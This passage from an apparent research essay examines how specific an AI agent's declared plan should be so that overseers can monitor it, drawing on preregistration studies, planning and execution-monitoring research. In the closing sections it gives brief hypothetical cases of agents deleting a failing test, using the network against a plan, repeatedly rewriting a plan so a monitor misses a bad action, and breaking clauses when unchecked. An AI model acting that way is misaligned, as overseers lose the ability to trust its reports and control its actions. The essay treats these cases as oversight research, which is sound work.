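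Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, scored plans from the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers file them. They randomly sampled 53 structured and 53 unstructured plans, but dropped one structured plan because its authors had withdrawn it. The structured form had 26 questions with detailed instructions, and a reviewer checked that the answers were complete. The unstructured form gave little guidance.

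The scorers considered 29 choices that researchers might exploit, taken from a list of 34 in Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues (2016), *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies*. One is how to handle outliers, or extreme values in the data. A plan scored 0 if it didn't mention outliers, and 1 if it mentioned them without saying exactly how the researchers would identify and treat them. It scored 2 if someone else could reproduce both steps, and 3 if it also stated that the researchers would use no other method.

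Structured plans had a median score of 0.81 out of 3, compared with 0.57 for unstructured ones. The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.49, which the researchers class as large. If we pick one plan of each kind at random, the structured one is 49 percentage points more likely to score higher than lower. But the people who wrote the plans chose which form to use, and the scorers could see the form, so it may not account for the whole difference.

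The improvement was greatest where the form included a direct question. The effect size was 0.83 for the criteria researchers would use to draw conclusions and 0.53 for the treatment of missing data. On several topics the form didn't cover, both kinds of plan scored close to zero. This suggests that an overseer who wants an agent to commit itself on some point, such as which files it may edit, should ask about it directly.

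No plan in either group got any credit for ruling out a switch to a different main outcome, because none stated that there would be no others. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that their standard was strict, since researchers may have assumed that anything they left out was excluded. The same question arises when an agent lists its steps. For example, if the agent in the small example plans to "test, edit, test" and its other two actions can be anything, 106 traces fit the plan, a restriction of 3.3 bits. If the other two can only be reads, 10 traces fit, a restriction of 6.7 bits. *Conformance checking* (Dunzer, Stierle and colleagues, 2019) describes procedural modelling languages, which define what is allowed, and declarative ones, which define what is not, so an unlisted action is forbidden in the first kind and allowed in the second. An agent that writes its plan in plain English has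 to state whether unlisted actions are allowed.

A plan can also score higher by leaving a subject out. The unstructured plans appeared to do better on blinding, which means keeping participants or experimenters from knowing who received which treatment. Most of them never mentioned blinding, so the scorers marked it "not applicable" and excluded it from the score. Most structured plans addressed it, often by saying that the study used none, and scored 0. Blinding may not belong on the scale at all. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* dropped it, along with random assignment and sample size calculation, on the grounds that these measure the quality of a study rather than the specificity of its plan. A scale for agents' plans could easily make the same mistake by giving points for running many tests, even though a plan to run none is just as specific.

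Two people scored each plan, and they gave the same score 75% of the time. Some of that agreement was easy to reach, because almost every plan scored 0 on several of the choices. The scorers agreed on the number of hypotheses in a plan in only 14% of cases. A sentence that mentions several outcomes, for example, might leave it unclear whether the researchers had one hypothesis or several. Similarly, two overseers who can't agree on how many clauses an agent's plan contains would disagree about what share of them the agent had kept.

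Scoring was also slow, at about two hours per plan in a trial run. A different test is whether someone could carry out the work from the plan alone. *The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues) applied this test to the preregistrations of 300 psychology studies and found that many lacked details of the method.

### Sampling a model's interpretations

A language model can run a low-effort version of that last test. In *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), a model writes several programs from the same description, and software groups the programs that behave alike. The spread across the groups indicates how ambiguous the description is. If all the programs behave the same way, the spread is zero and the description appears to be clear.

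But a model may interpret a vague description the same way every time. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested this on descriptions that left out necessary information. In a set of short Python problems, for 50% to 73% of these descriptions, a model wrote ten programs that the researchers could not tell apart by behaviour. With 25 programs, the figure was still 24% to 62%. In those cases, the programs match because of the model's own tendencies, and a different model or a person might interpret the description differently.

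The result also depends on how many samples the overseer takes. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had a model translate 161 programming tasks into formal specifications. The average spread was 1.4 bits with 5 translations per task, 2.8 bits with 30 and 3.2 bits with 50. Some of that spread may come from translation errors. Sampling can reveal readings of a plan that its author overlooked, but a low score doesn't show that the plan is specific.

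### Weighting the traces that matter

Length is a poor substitute for these measures, because a longer plan can exclude less. For example, "no network except to read the date library's documentation" is longer than "no network" but excludes fewer traces. The structured preregistrations contained answers to 26 questions, yet even the best scored only 1.47 out of 3.

A different weakness of counts and human scores is that their weights are arbitrary. A count weights every trace equally, and Bakker and colleagues weighted all 29 choices equally, although some overlapped and so counted more than once. An overseer, however, cares more about some behaviour than about the rest.

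One remedy is to weight each trace by how likely the agent is to produce it. If P is the probability that the agent would satisfy the plan without being given it, the restriction is −log₂ P bits. Suppose that in past runs the agent used the network one time in eight and edited before testing three times in four. "No network" then restricts the agent by only 0.2 bits, and "a test before any edit" restricts it by 2 bits. The plain count ranked them in the opposite order because it gave full weight to thousands of network calls that this agent would never make.

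Process miners have tools for this kind of weighting. *Entropia* (Polyvyanyy, García-Bañuelos and colleagues, 2020) presents software that compares how often traces occur in a log with how probable a model makes them. One of its measures is the average number of bits needed to encode a logged trace using the model's probabilities. An agent's plan rarely states probabilities, so the overseer would have to estimate them from earlier runs of the same agent on similar tasks.

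Weighting by frequency can also change a plan's fitness. The middle plan permits 98 of the 100 acceptable traces, but if the two it forbids make up 30% of the agent's successful runs, perhaps because the agent often needs to look something up online, its weighted fitness is 0.70.

Frequency alone would give too little weight to rare disasters. Suppose that one run in a hundred leaks customer data over the network, and that the overseer considers a leak a thousand times as bad as an edit made too early. The expected harm per run is 10 units from leaks and 0.75 from early edits, so "no network" prevents about 93% of it and is again the more valuable clause. The factor of a thousand is the overseer's judgment, and at a factor of fifty the test clause would be more valuable.

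## What goes wrong when a plan is fixed in too much detail?

Each clause in a plan depends on what the planner expects the agent to find, and some of those expectations turn out to be wrong. Suppose each clause has a 98% chance of staying workable, meaning the agent can follow it and still do the task sensibly. If clauses fail independently, all n clauses stay workable with probability 0.98ⁿ.

| Clauses in the plan | Chance that all stay workable | Average number that fail per run |
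|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 20 | 67% | 0.4 |
| 50 | 36% | 1 |

A plan that named all 59 actions of a typical session in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data would stay workable only 30% of the time.

Clauses don't fail independently, because many of them rest on the same assumption. Most of the detailed plan for the date-parsing bug makes sense only if the fault is in the date module. If the fault is in the time-zone code, dozens of clauses fail together. If a plan has fifty clauses, each with a 2% chance of failing, and all of them depend on one assumption, the plan stays workable in 98% of runs. If instead no two clauses ever fail in the same run, exactly one fails in every run. Both cases average one failed clause per run, but shared assumptions concentrate the failures in fewer runs.

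The 98% figure also varies from clause to clause. A planner can predict the first command much better than the thirtieth, which depends on the results of the previous twenty-nine. A clause can rule out a lot without depending on a guess. For example, "use no network" fails only if the task turns out to need the network. "Change line 212" is riskier because it fails if the fault is on any other line.

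When a clause in the plan becomes unworkable, the agent can follow it anyway and probably fail the task. It can depart from the plan, which alerts the overseer even though the action is sensible. Or it can revise the plan, but if it does this often, the plan no longer works as a commitment.

### Bold and cautious agents

Long before language models, researchers were studying when an agent should stick to its plan. In 1990 Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced the Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent moves tiles into holes and avoids obstacles. Objects appear and disappear at a rate the experimenter sets, so an agent on its way to a hole may find that the hole has gone or a better one has opened nearby.

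*Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finish a plan before reconsidering it, with cautious agents, which reconsider often. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly or planning took a long time, because cautious agents spent much of their time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly and planning took little time, because they noticed sooner that a plan had become pointless.

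Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports a later replication in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to manage its fuel and scored more for matching a tile's shape to the hole. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs for each combination. The least committed agent stopped to weigh every change it noticed, while the most committed one seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan.

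More committed agents generally scored higher, though beyond a certain point extra commitment made no difference. The most committed agent's advantage over the least committed one was small in slow worlds, grew as the world sped up, then shrank again. It was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest of the eleven rates. At the fastest rate, both agents failed at nearly everything. Pollack explains the rise and fall by two opposing effects of a faster world, in which an agent gains more by not stopping to think but also loses more by ignoring a new opportunity.

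Commitment never hurt performance in this experiment, whereas Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents were outperformed in some fast-changing worlds. One possible reason is that Pollack's strategy includes an override, which lets the agent consider a new option that conflicts with its plan if the option looks important enough.

These experiments varied how often an agent reconsidered its plan but not how detailed the plan was, so they are indirect evidence about specificity. They do show that keeping to a plan can benefit the agent as well as an overseer, and brittleness should be weighed against that benefit.

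The Tileworld also differs from most software tasks because its grid changes while the agent is working. The code with the date bug mostly stays the same, and the surprises are in files the planner hasn't read. An agent can avoid many of those surprises by exploring before it plans, as Claude Code does in plan mode. In a changing world, extra preparation can backfire because, as Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) point out, the longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine its assumptions. A very detailed plan may be partly out of date by the time it is finished.

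Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, let the agent decide during the run whether to reconsider. At each point, it estimates how much stopping to think would improve its next action, and does so only if the gain outweighs the loss from the delay. This agent outperformed agents with a fixed policy in the Tileworld. However, it has to know how the environment tends to change, which Schut and Wooldridge concede may be a very demanding assumption. The method is also less attractive to an overseer than to the agent's designer, because the agent decides how firmly it is committed.

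### Planning for every contingency

A planner could try to avoid brittleness by adding more detail, so that the plan covers every surprise in advance. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed such plans for robots. Unlike a conventional plan, a universal plan doesn't start from a known point. It specifies a goal and a reaction to each situation the robot might meet on the way. Which reactions the robot uses depends on what happens in the environment.

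A universal plan is attractive as a commitment because an overseer who knows what the robot sensed can look up the one action that complies, and because no surprise can make the plan unworkable if it really covers every situation.

The trouble is its size. Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), treats a universal plan as a function that assigns an action to every situation. If the robot has n independent yes/no sensors, there are 2ⁿ situations, which is 1,024 for ten sensors and more than a billion for thirty. A robot could store the plan more compactly than as a full table, for instance as an electronic circuit that turns sensor readings into actions. To see how much this helps, Ginsberg counted circuits. With a possible actions, there are (2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ) different universal plans, because the circuit can switch each action on or off in each situation. A circuit with g two-input gates can take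 at most

16ᵍ (g + n)^(2g + a)

different forms. Each gate is one of 16 types, and each of the 2g gate inputs and a action outputs connects to one of g + n signals. For there to be as many circuits as plans, g has to grow roughly in line with 2ⁿ. Most universal plans therefore have no compact form.

The argument is about most plans, so useful plans could be exceptions if they are unusually regular. Ginsberg accepts this in principle but is pessimistic about it. One example is a robot that must stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", a task with more than 9! = 362,880 situations. Nils Nilsson had written a universal plan for this task, but only by assuming special sensors, such as one that reports how much of the word is already in place. *Penguins Can Make Cake*, a reply to Ginsberg, describes a system called Blockhead that solves the fruitcake problem efficiently. So a clever representation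 can make at least some problems manageable even when the number of situations makes them look hopeless.

Ginsberg also doubts that anyone can list the right reactions. Schoppers had imagined a baby who wanders about and knocks over the robot's blocks. A person whose block the baby keeps moving might carry both blocks at once, place them in a different order, or shut the baby in the bathroom. The best choice depends on details that few planners would think to include, such as whose baby it is.

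The plan for the date bug would grow in the same way. If it had a separate branch for each combination of answers to ten yes/no questions, such as whether the fault is in the date module and whether the agent can reproduce it, it would have 1,024 branches, more than any reviewer would read. But Ginsberg doesn't object to planning for the reasonably likely contingencies, as long as the agent can plan again when something else happens. The table could include "plan" as one of its actions, an idea Ginsberg credits to Nilsson. For the date bug, an overseer could accept a short plan with the clause "if the fault is outside the date module, stop and submit a new plan", which covers every other location.

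### Over-specified plans for web tasks

Language-model agents often write more detailed plans than people do. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave agents 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding a shop's opening hours. They compared plans that GPT-5 nano wrote in ordinary English with plans it wrote in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal language in which each step is an action with stated preconditions and effects. A typical PDDL step is (filter_by_price "low").

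A model then matched each plan against a human one:

| | Human plan | English plan | PDDL plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of subgoals | 3.0 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Human steps with one exact match | n/a | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| Human steps split into several | n/a | 29.5% | 22.7% |
| Human steps missing | n/a | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Model's steps with no human counterpart | n/a | 29.4% | 15.4% |
| Average number of actions taken | 7.1 | 11.9 | 8.9 |

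The English plans split a human step about seven times as often as they left one out. In one case, the agent had to find a winter coat in a given size on clearance. Its eight-step English plan told it to select controls that the site might not have, such as a clearance filter.

The other two models were less consistent. Claude Haiku 4.5 split 30.8% of human steps and missed 7.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash split 18.5% and missed 11.6%, and its English plans averaged 3.6 subgoals, close to the human figure.

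The human plans were short because the researchers built them from the benchmark's annotations, which marked only the points that a successful run must pass through. A model that splits one of these steps therefore isn't necessarily making a mistake. 68% of the splits in English plans and 73% of those in PDDL plans turned a subgoal the agent couldn't carry out into smaller ones it could. But splitting a subgoal that was already compact sometimes made it harder to carry out.

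Overall, agents did better with the human plans than with the English ones, and the PDDL plans worked nearly as well as the human plans. The English plans also contained many irrelevant steps, so excess detail may not explain the whole difference. Planning was not the agents' main problem, since GPT-5 nano completed only 36.4% of the tasks even with a human plan. It often repeated actions that had no effect, and 32% of the web addresses it tried to open directly did not lead to a working page.

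Aghzal and colleagues then let agents that had failed write new plans using what they had learned about the site. The new English plans were even less like the human ones. They split 33.8% of the human steps, and the share of their own steps with no human counterpart rose to 35.0%. The new PDDL plans split slightly fewer steps than before but missed 14.5% of them, up from 2.2%. Yet agents completed substantially more subgoals and more tasks with the new plans, although Gemini 2.5 Flash gained little. The English plans became both more detailed and more successful, which suggests that the harmful details are the ones a planner makes up about things it hasn't seen.

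The form of a plan seems to matter less than what the planner knows. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (Zambrano, Marjanović et al., 2026) compared numbered lists, checklists, pseudocode and narrative paragraphs on 158 web tasks, chosen because five models without a separate planner had failed them in all 25 attempts. One model wrote a plan from the goal and a screenshot of the first page, and a model then carried it out in up to 30 actions. The researchers tested nine pairings of planner and executor, with five runs per task.

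No plan format was best in all nine pairings. Formats were ranked by how many tasks the agent solved at least once. Checklists came first in three pairings, numbered lists in two, and pseudocode and narrative in one each. Lists and narratives tied in the other two. The best result was 10.7% of tasks, from numbered lists that GPT-4.1 mini wrote for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One task is worth about 0.6 percentage points, so most of the differences between formats came to a handful of tasks.

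This experiment changed the layout of the plans without controlling how much they ruled out, and the prompt for numbered lists included a warning against over-specifying. The most relevant evidence comes from a side test on 14 easy tasks, where Zambrano and colleagues report that executors sometimes failed because a plan told them to look for exact words or sections when a looser search would have worked. This was rare, since the agents solved every easy task at least once in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and format.

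### Choosing how much detail to write

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, tested the effect of plan detail more directly. Their system, AdaPlan-H, writes a plan in up to three levels. The top level is a complete but rough plan, and each further level breaks the previous level's steps into smaller ones. To train the planner, they had GPT-4o write three-level plans from records of successful runs. They then tried each plan with one, two or three levels and kept the version that scored best with the fewest levels.

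They also trained planners that always wrote plans with the same number of levels. The table compares them on two text-based benchmarks, one of household tasks (ALFWorld) and one of science experiments (ScienceWorld). Scores are out of 100. In the last row, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, carries out the adaptive planner's plans.

| Levels of detail | Household, familiar | Household, unfamiliar | Science, familiar | Science, unfamiliar |
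|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25.7 | 23.9 | 53.3 | 49.6 |
| Two | 52.9 | 38.1 | 50.1 | 52.6 |
| Three | 50.0 | 50.8 | 62.6 | 56.0 |
| Adaptive | 54.3 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 55.3 |

In Tan and colleagues' experiments, more detail usually helped. They conclude that too many levels can hurt performance, but the evidence for this is thin. Going from two levels to three lowered the score in only one column, by 2.9 points, and three fixed levels beat the adaptive planner on both sets of science tasks.

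This is probably because even the third level didn't specify exact actions or have to name particular objects, and because the planner had learned from successful runs in the same simulated worlds, so its details were based on what had worked there. Plans from GPT-4o, which didn't have this training, could lower the success rate. On familiar household tasks, Qwen2.5 7B succeeded 71.7% of the time with no plan, 56.4% with GPT-4o's plans and 85.0% with the trained planner's.

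Another approach is to put off the details until the agent needs them. In Yu, Zhang and colleagues' *RECODE* (2025), a plan is a short program whose steps can be empty functions, such as "prepare breakfast". When the agent reaches an empty function, the model fills it in, using the information the agent has by then. The new code can contain further empty functions, and the process continues until only basic actions remain.

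With GPT-4o mini, ReCode averaged 60.8 out of 100 over household, science and shopping tasks. The best alternative averaged 50.3. This was AdaPlanner, which writes a sequence of actions in advance and revises it after feedback. But on familiar science tasks ReCode scored 42.8, while an agent that chose one action at a time scored 47.0.

Yu and colleagues also varied how many layers deep ReCode could break a step into smaller ones. On the familiar science tasks, the score peaked at 43.2 with a limit of eight layers and fell when the limit was much lower or much higher. They suggest that too many layers fragment the agent's decisions. This is the clearest sign in these studies that an agent can divide a task too finely, though it comes from one model on one set of tasks.

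A robot experiment comparing Code-as-Policies with ReCode is the closest thing to a test of early against late detail. A simulated arm had to pick up or pull a cube, with 50 attempts at each task. Code-as-Policies wrote the complete program before the arm moved, while ReCode filled in its program along the way.

| Model and task | Complete program first | Filled in along the way |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, pick up | 34% | 78% |
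| GPT-4o mini, pull | 34% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, pick up | 82% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, pull | 44% | 100% |

Adding detail late worked better every time. But an overseer would have almost nothing to check at the start, because ReCode begins with a single empty function with the task instruction and the first observation. This function permits anything that might count as doing the task.

The models in all these experiments were small or are now old, and stronger planners presumably guess better. A plan of fifty clauses, each with a 99.8% chance of staying workable, is about as robust as a plan of five clauses with a 98% chance each. A better planner can therefore include more detail, but only where it has some basis for its guesses.

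### False alarms and constant revision

These studies mostly measured whether agents completed their tasks. An overseer who treats the plan as a commitment also has to deal with agents that sensibly depart from it. Suppose an agent does 100 runs and departs from every clause that becomes unworkable. In two of the runs, it also does something seriously wrong, which breaks one clause. If each clause has a 98% chance of staying workable, a plan with fifty clauses would produce about 100 harmless alarms and two serious ones. A plan with five clauses would produce about ten harmless alarms. If the shorter plan still catches both bad runs, one alarm in six is serious, compared with one in 51 for the longer plan. The longer plan might catch bad runs that the shorter one misses, but even if it caught four, only one alarm in 26 would be serious.

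The average number of alarms is the same whether clauses fail independently or together. If they fail together, the overseer gets many alarms from a few runs and may be able to trace them to one wrong assumption, which is easier than investigating each alarm separately.

More clauses also give the monitor more chances to make a mistake. Aghzal and colleagues used a language model to judge whether an agent had achieved each subgoal, and it agreed with their verdict in 41 of 50 cases. At that rate, if errors are independent, the model would match their verdict on every subgoal in about 55% of plans with three subgoals, but only about a third of plans with five or six.

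An agent can avoid these alarms by revising its plan whenever something unexpected happens. Zambrano and colleagues compared agents that kept one plan throughout with an agent that replanned at every step, using the same model to write the plan and choose the action. They concluded that a fixed plan gives more consistent results. Among tasks that Gemini 2.5 Flash solved at least once, it succeeded in 53% of runs with a fixed numbered list and 39% with constant replanning. But with constant replanning it solved more tasks at least once (9.5% compared with 5.7%) and had a slightly higher overall success rate (3.7% compared with 3.0%). So constant replanning didn't clearly make the agent worse.

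Letting the agent revise its plan before every action would make the plan nearly useless as a commitment. In one run, a replanning agent had to reduce the price of a product by 10%. It calculated the new price correctly and entered it. Then, instead of saving the change, it reduced the price again, and kept doing so until it reached the 30-step limit. A monitor that compared each action only with the latest plan could have missed this, because the agent could add each new reduction to the plan before making it. If the agent had been held to a plan to reduce the price once and then save, the second reduction would have violated that plan.

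## Which parts of a plan should be monitored?

A robot carrying out a plan can't check everything around it after every step, and most changes don't affect its task. Since the 1970s, researchers in automated planning have studied which changes are worth monitoring. Their findings suggest where an agent's plan needs detailed clauses and where detail mostly triggers alarms about harmless changes.

### Preconditions, effects and causal links

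These methods start from a description of each action. *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression* (Muise, McIlraith and Beck, 2011) uses a standard form in which an action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can carry it out, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. A causal link connects a step that makes a condition true to a later step that needs it.

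Suppose an agent plans to fix the date-parsing bug in three steps:

| Step | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Write a test that shows the fault | The agent can reproduce the fault | The new test exists |
| Edit the date module | The new test exists; the fault is in the date module | The date code is correct |
| Run the full test suite | The new test exists; the date code is correct; the test environment works | The suite has passed |

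The edit and the test run both need the test, so writing the test has a causal link to each of them. The edit also has a causal link to the test run.

The simplest monitor checks a step's preconditions just before it and its effects just after. Reece and Tate (1994) point out in *Synthesizing Protection Monitors from Causal Structure* that such a monitor can detect problems late. If one step produces a condition that another step needs several days later, and something undoes the condition in between, the monitor detects this only when the later step is about to start.

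Their system therefore creates a monitor for each causal link. The planner supplies the condition, the value it should have, the steps that can produce it and the step that needs it. The monitor is active from the time the condition should hold until execution has passed the step that needs it. For the date bug, a monitor would watch the new test from the moment the agent writes it until the suite has run. If anyone deletes the test during the edit, the monitor raises an alarm immediately.

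The system can respond by taking another action to restore the condition or by asking the planner to repair the plan. If there is too little time for a repair, it can abandon the plan. Reece and Tate concede that the approach is limited by the system's sensors, since the monitors react only to changes the sensors detect.

Causal links also show where a plan can leave the order of steps open. Muise and colleagues removed every unnecessary ordering from plans with a fixed sequence. On standard benchmark problems, the looser plans stayed usable in up to 2.5 times as many situations, though the count includes some situations that could never arise. In a domain designed to bring out the difference, random events kept making facts false. As the plans got longer, the fixed sequence's success rate fell towards zero, while the looser plan always succeeded. A clause that fixes the order of two independent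 steps therefore makes a plan more brittle without protecting anything a later step needs.

### Watching the reasons for a plan

A planner also relies on facts when it chooses between plans. *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Veloso, Pollack and Cox, 1998) describes a planner that records the facts behind each decision and monitors only those. The paper addresses planning that takes hours or days, during which the world can change.

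Some monitored facts support the current plan. If the plan is to land a helicopter in Pittsburgh, the planner watches the weather there, because fog would force it to change the plan. Other facts explain why the planner rejected an alternative. If it preferred to land in Washington but ruled that out because of fog, it watches the weather there too and can reconsider if the fog clears. A third kind of monitor tracks a group of things. If the plan is to load every package in Pittsburgh, the planner watches for new packages there, because they would also have to be loaded.

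When one of these facts changes, the planner may need to add steps, cut steps it no longer needs, or switch to an alternative it had rejected. Veloso and colleagues tested this mainly on artificial problems with plans of up to 30 steps. When a shortcut opened up during planning, the planner with monitors switched to it and finished sooner, though it saved less time when the shortcut appeared late. When a necessary condition disappeared, the planner without monitors produced plans that didn't work. The experiments were preliminary, and the researchers had not yet worked out how the planner should decide which changes to act on.

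An agent could record its reasons in the same way. For example, it could write, "Edit only the date module, because the error message points there." The reason doesn't change which actions are forbidden, but it lets the overseer see which fact the restriction depends on, and so what to check if the agent asks to edit something else.

### Working backwards from the goal

Regression is a method for calculating which conditions matter at each point in a plan. It starts from the goal and works backwards through the steps. In the simple setting that Muise and colleagues use, the calculation for one action is

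R(ψ, a) = (ψ \ ADD(a)) ∪ PRE(a)

Here ψ is the set of conditions that must hold after action a, ADD(a) is what the action makes true, and PRE(a) is its preconditions. We remove from ψ whatever the action makes true and add the action's preconditions. This works only if the action doesn't make anything in ψ false.

The goal for the date bug is that the date code is correct and the suite has passed.

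1. Running the suite supplies the pass. It needs the new test, correct date code and a working test environment, so those three conditions must hold just before the run.
2. The edit supplies the correct date code. It needs the new test and needs the fault to be in the date module. Just before the edit, then, the test must exist, the fault must be in the date module and the environment must work.
3. Writing the test supplies the test and needs a fault that the agent can reproduce. At the start, the agent must be able to reproduce the fault, the fault must be in the date module and the environment must work.

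If the plan included another edit after the test run, the calculation would fail at that edit, because changing the code makes the earlier pass out of date.

Suppose that just before the edit, the network goes down, a colleague rewrites the documentation, and the fault becomes impossible to reproduce by hand. None of these changes affects a condition listed for that point, so the monitor can ignore all three. But if the fault turns out to be in the time-zone code, the plan no longer works. The list includes a working environment from the start, although only the last step needs it, so a monitor can report a broken environment before the agent writes any code.

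Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, prove that these conditions determine whether the rest of a plan will reach the goal, provided that the actions are described correctly. Their algorithm continues from the latest step whose conditions hold, or makes a new plan if there is no such step. For example, if a colleague has already supplied the test and the fix, the agent can go straight to running the suite.

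How much a monitor can ignore depends heavily on the task. *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (Little and Muise, 2026) applied a form of regression to eight planning domains, including lift scheduling and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In one domain, the monitor could ignore 73% of the variables on average over a plan. In Sokoban it could ignore none, because those problems have very few independent variables and almost all of them matter.

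They then changed one variable at a random point in each simulated run and checked whether the existing plan could still reach the goal if resumed from some step. The share of runs that could continue ranged from 0.25% to 72% on the smallest problem in each domain, and from 0.2% to 48% on the largest. So even with a good list of relevant conditions, an overseer should expect some tasks where nearly every unexpected change requires a new plan.

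### Is the plan still the best one?

A plan can still work after a better one has become available. Fritz and McIlraith's main contribution is a way to check for this without replanning from scratch. Alongside each step, they store a formula for the cost of the remaining plan and formulas for the alternatives the planner considered. When something changes, the monitor recalculates only the formulas that depend on it.

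One of their examples is an agent that drives to a market, buys what it needs and returns to a depot. Suppose the trip to the first market costs 10 and items there cost 3 each, while the trip to the second costs 20 and items cost 2 each. For five items, the first market is cheaper, at 25 against 30. If the order grows to fifteen items, the second is cheaper, at 50 against 55. The monitor can detect this change by putting the new number of items into each plan's cost formula. It can ignore a price change at a market that none of the stored plans visits.

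Fritz and McIlraith tested the method on nine problems of this kind. They changed one fact at a time, for example by multiplying a number by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5, which gave 2,574 cases. The monitor was on average 209 times as fast as planning from scratch, and was slower in only eight cases.

| Result after the change | Cases |
|---|---|
| Monitor confirmed that the plan was still the best | 1,785 |
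| Monitor could not confirm it, but replanning did | 340 |
| A better plan existed | 344 |
| The plan no longer worked | 105 |

After about 83% of the changes, the original plan was still the best one, and only 4% of the changes stopped it from working. These were artificial changes to simple problems, so the percentages won't carry over to software. But they suggest that an agent that revises its plan after every surprise may make many unnecessary revisions.

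### What a check costs

A condition can be relevant and still not be worth checking. Boutilier (2000), in *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, treats each check as a decision. In the simplest case, the agent should check a precondition if

p × (v_early − v_late) > c

where p is the probability that the precondition has failed, v_early is the value of the best plan if the agent learns of the failure now, v_late is the value if it finds out by trying the step, and c is the cost of the check.

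Suppose the full test suite takes an hour, and there is a 5% chance that a broken environment will waste that hour. Checking the environment first saves three minutes on average. The check is worthwhile if it takes a few seconds, but not if the agent has to wait ten minutes for a colleague to reply.

The best time to check is harder to work out. Boutilier gives the example of a driver going from A to C through B, when the road from B to C may be closed. Checking at A leaves the driver more detours, but the road might close after the driver sets off. Whether to check at A also depends on whether the driver will check again at B.

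The full calculation needs the probability of each failure, the loss it would cause, the value of the best alternative at every point, and the accuracy of each check. It is also slow. On the hardware of the time, the calculation took 2.7 hours for an easy three-step problem, and Boutilier stopped it after 21 hours on a harder one. Treating each precondition separately solved the easy problem in under six seconds. The resulting decisions were on average within 5% of the best achievable value, though up to 17% below it in the worst case. Both versions assume that preconditions fail independently, which is doubtful for a plan whose clauses rest on the same guess about where the fault is.

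In *A Temporal Logic-Based Planning and Execution Monitoring System*, Kvarnström, Heintz and Doherty (2008) describe a monitor they built for unmanned helicopters that deliver food and medicine after a disaster. They write the conditions it checks in a logic that can express time and order. One formula requires a box to be attached within five seconds of the start of the "attach" action and to stay attached until the helicopter deliberately detaches it.

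The system can derive formulas like this automatically from preconditions, effects and causal links, but a designer marks which ones it should monitor. Kvarnström and colleagues favor selective monitoring because some violations do little harm, some information takes substantial resources to gather, and some checks would interrupt the mission. The designer also has to decide how quickly an alarm should go off. If a single high speed reading triggers it, a faulty sensor will cause false alarms, but requiring several high readings delays the detection of real speeding.

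Evaluating the formulas took little computing power. With ten readings a second, 5% of a 1.4 GHz processor could handle 75 or 125 formulas, depending on the type. Any bottleneck was in collecting and processing the sensor data. The same is probably true for software agents, where a program can compare a log with a hundred rules almost instantly, but a clause that needs a person's judgment or another full test run takes much longer to check.

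### Is the agent doing what it said?

Most of this research is about whether the plan can still work, and assumes that the robot is trying to follow it. An overseer also needs to know whether the agent is doing what it said it would do. An agent can break a plan that would have worked, or follow one that no longer makes sense.

Regression does little to check the agent's conduct, because it tests only the state of the world. If the agent copied its fix from a website, the date code would be just as correct as if the agent had worked the fix out itself, so the monitor would let the plan continue even though the agent had broken the clause "use no network". Fritz and McIlraith's algorithm also lets an agent skip any step whose result is already in place. That is sensible for a robot, but an overseer may have wanted the step for its own sake. Monitoring whether a plan is still the best has the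 same limitation. It can show that the agent had a good reason to depart from the plan, but not whether the agent departed from it.

Monitors based on causal links are partly useful for overseeing an agent. They detect that the new test has disappeared, whoever deleted it. But Reece and Tate assume that if a condition no longer holds after the step that produced it succeeded, something in the environment must have undone it. An overseer can't assume this, since the agent itself may have deleted the test because the test kept failing. The overseer has to check the trace to find out.

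Recording the reasons for a plan helps an overseer interpret departures from it. Suppose the agent said it would edit only the date module because the error message pointed there, and then edited the time-zone code. This breaks the commitment, but it was probably sensible if the trace shows that a new error message pointed to the time-zone code before the edit. Without such a message, the overseer has more reason to worry.

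The Linköping group's formulas apply most directly because they can refer to both the agent's actions and the world. Each action has a flag that is true while the action is running. Kvarnström and colleagues use these flags mainly to check that actions succeed, but an overseer could use them just as well to state that no edit may run before a test.

An overseer can also adapt Boutilier's calculation by replacing the probability that a precondition fails with the probability that the agent breaks a clause. Unlike a road closure, though, a broken clause might become more likely if the agent can tell that nobody is checking it. The probability would then depend on which clauses the overseer checks, and the overseer might have to check some at random even when the calculation implies that checking them isn't worthwhile.

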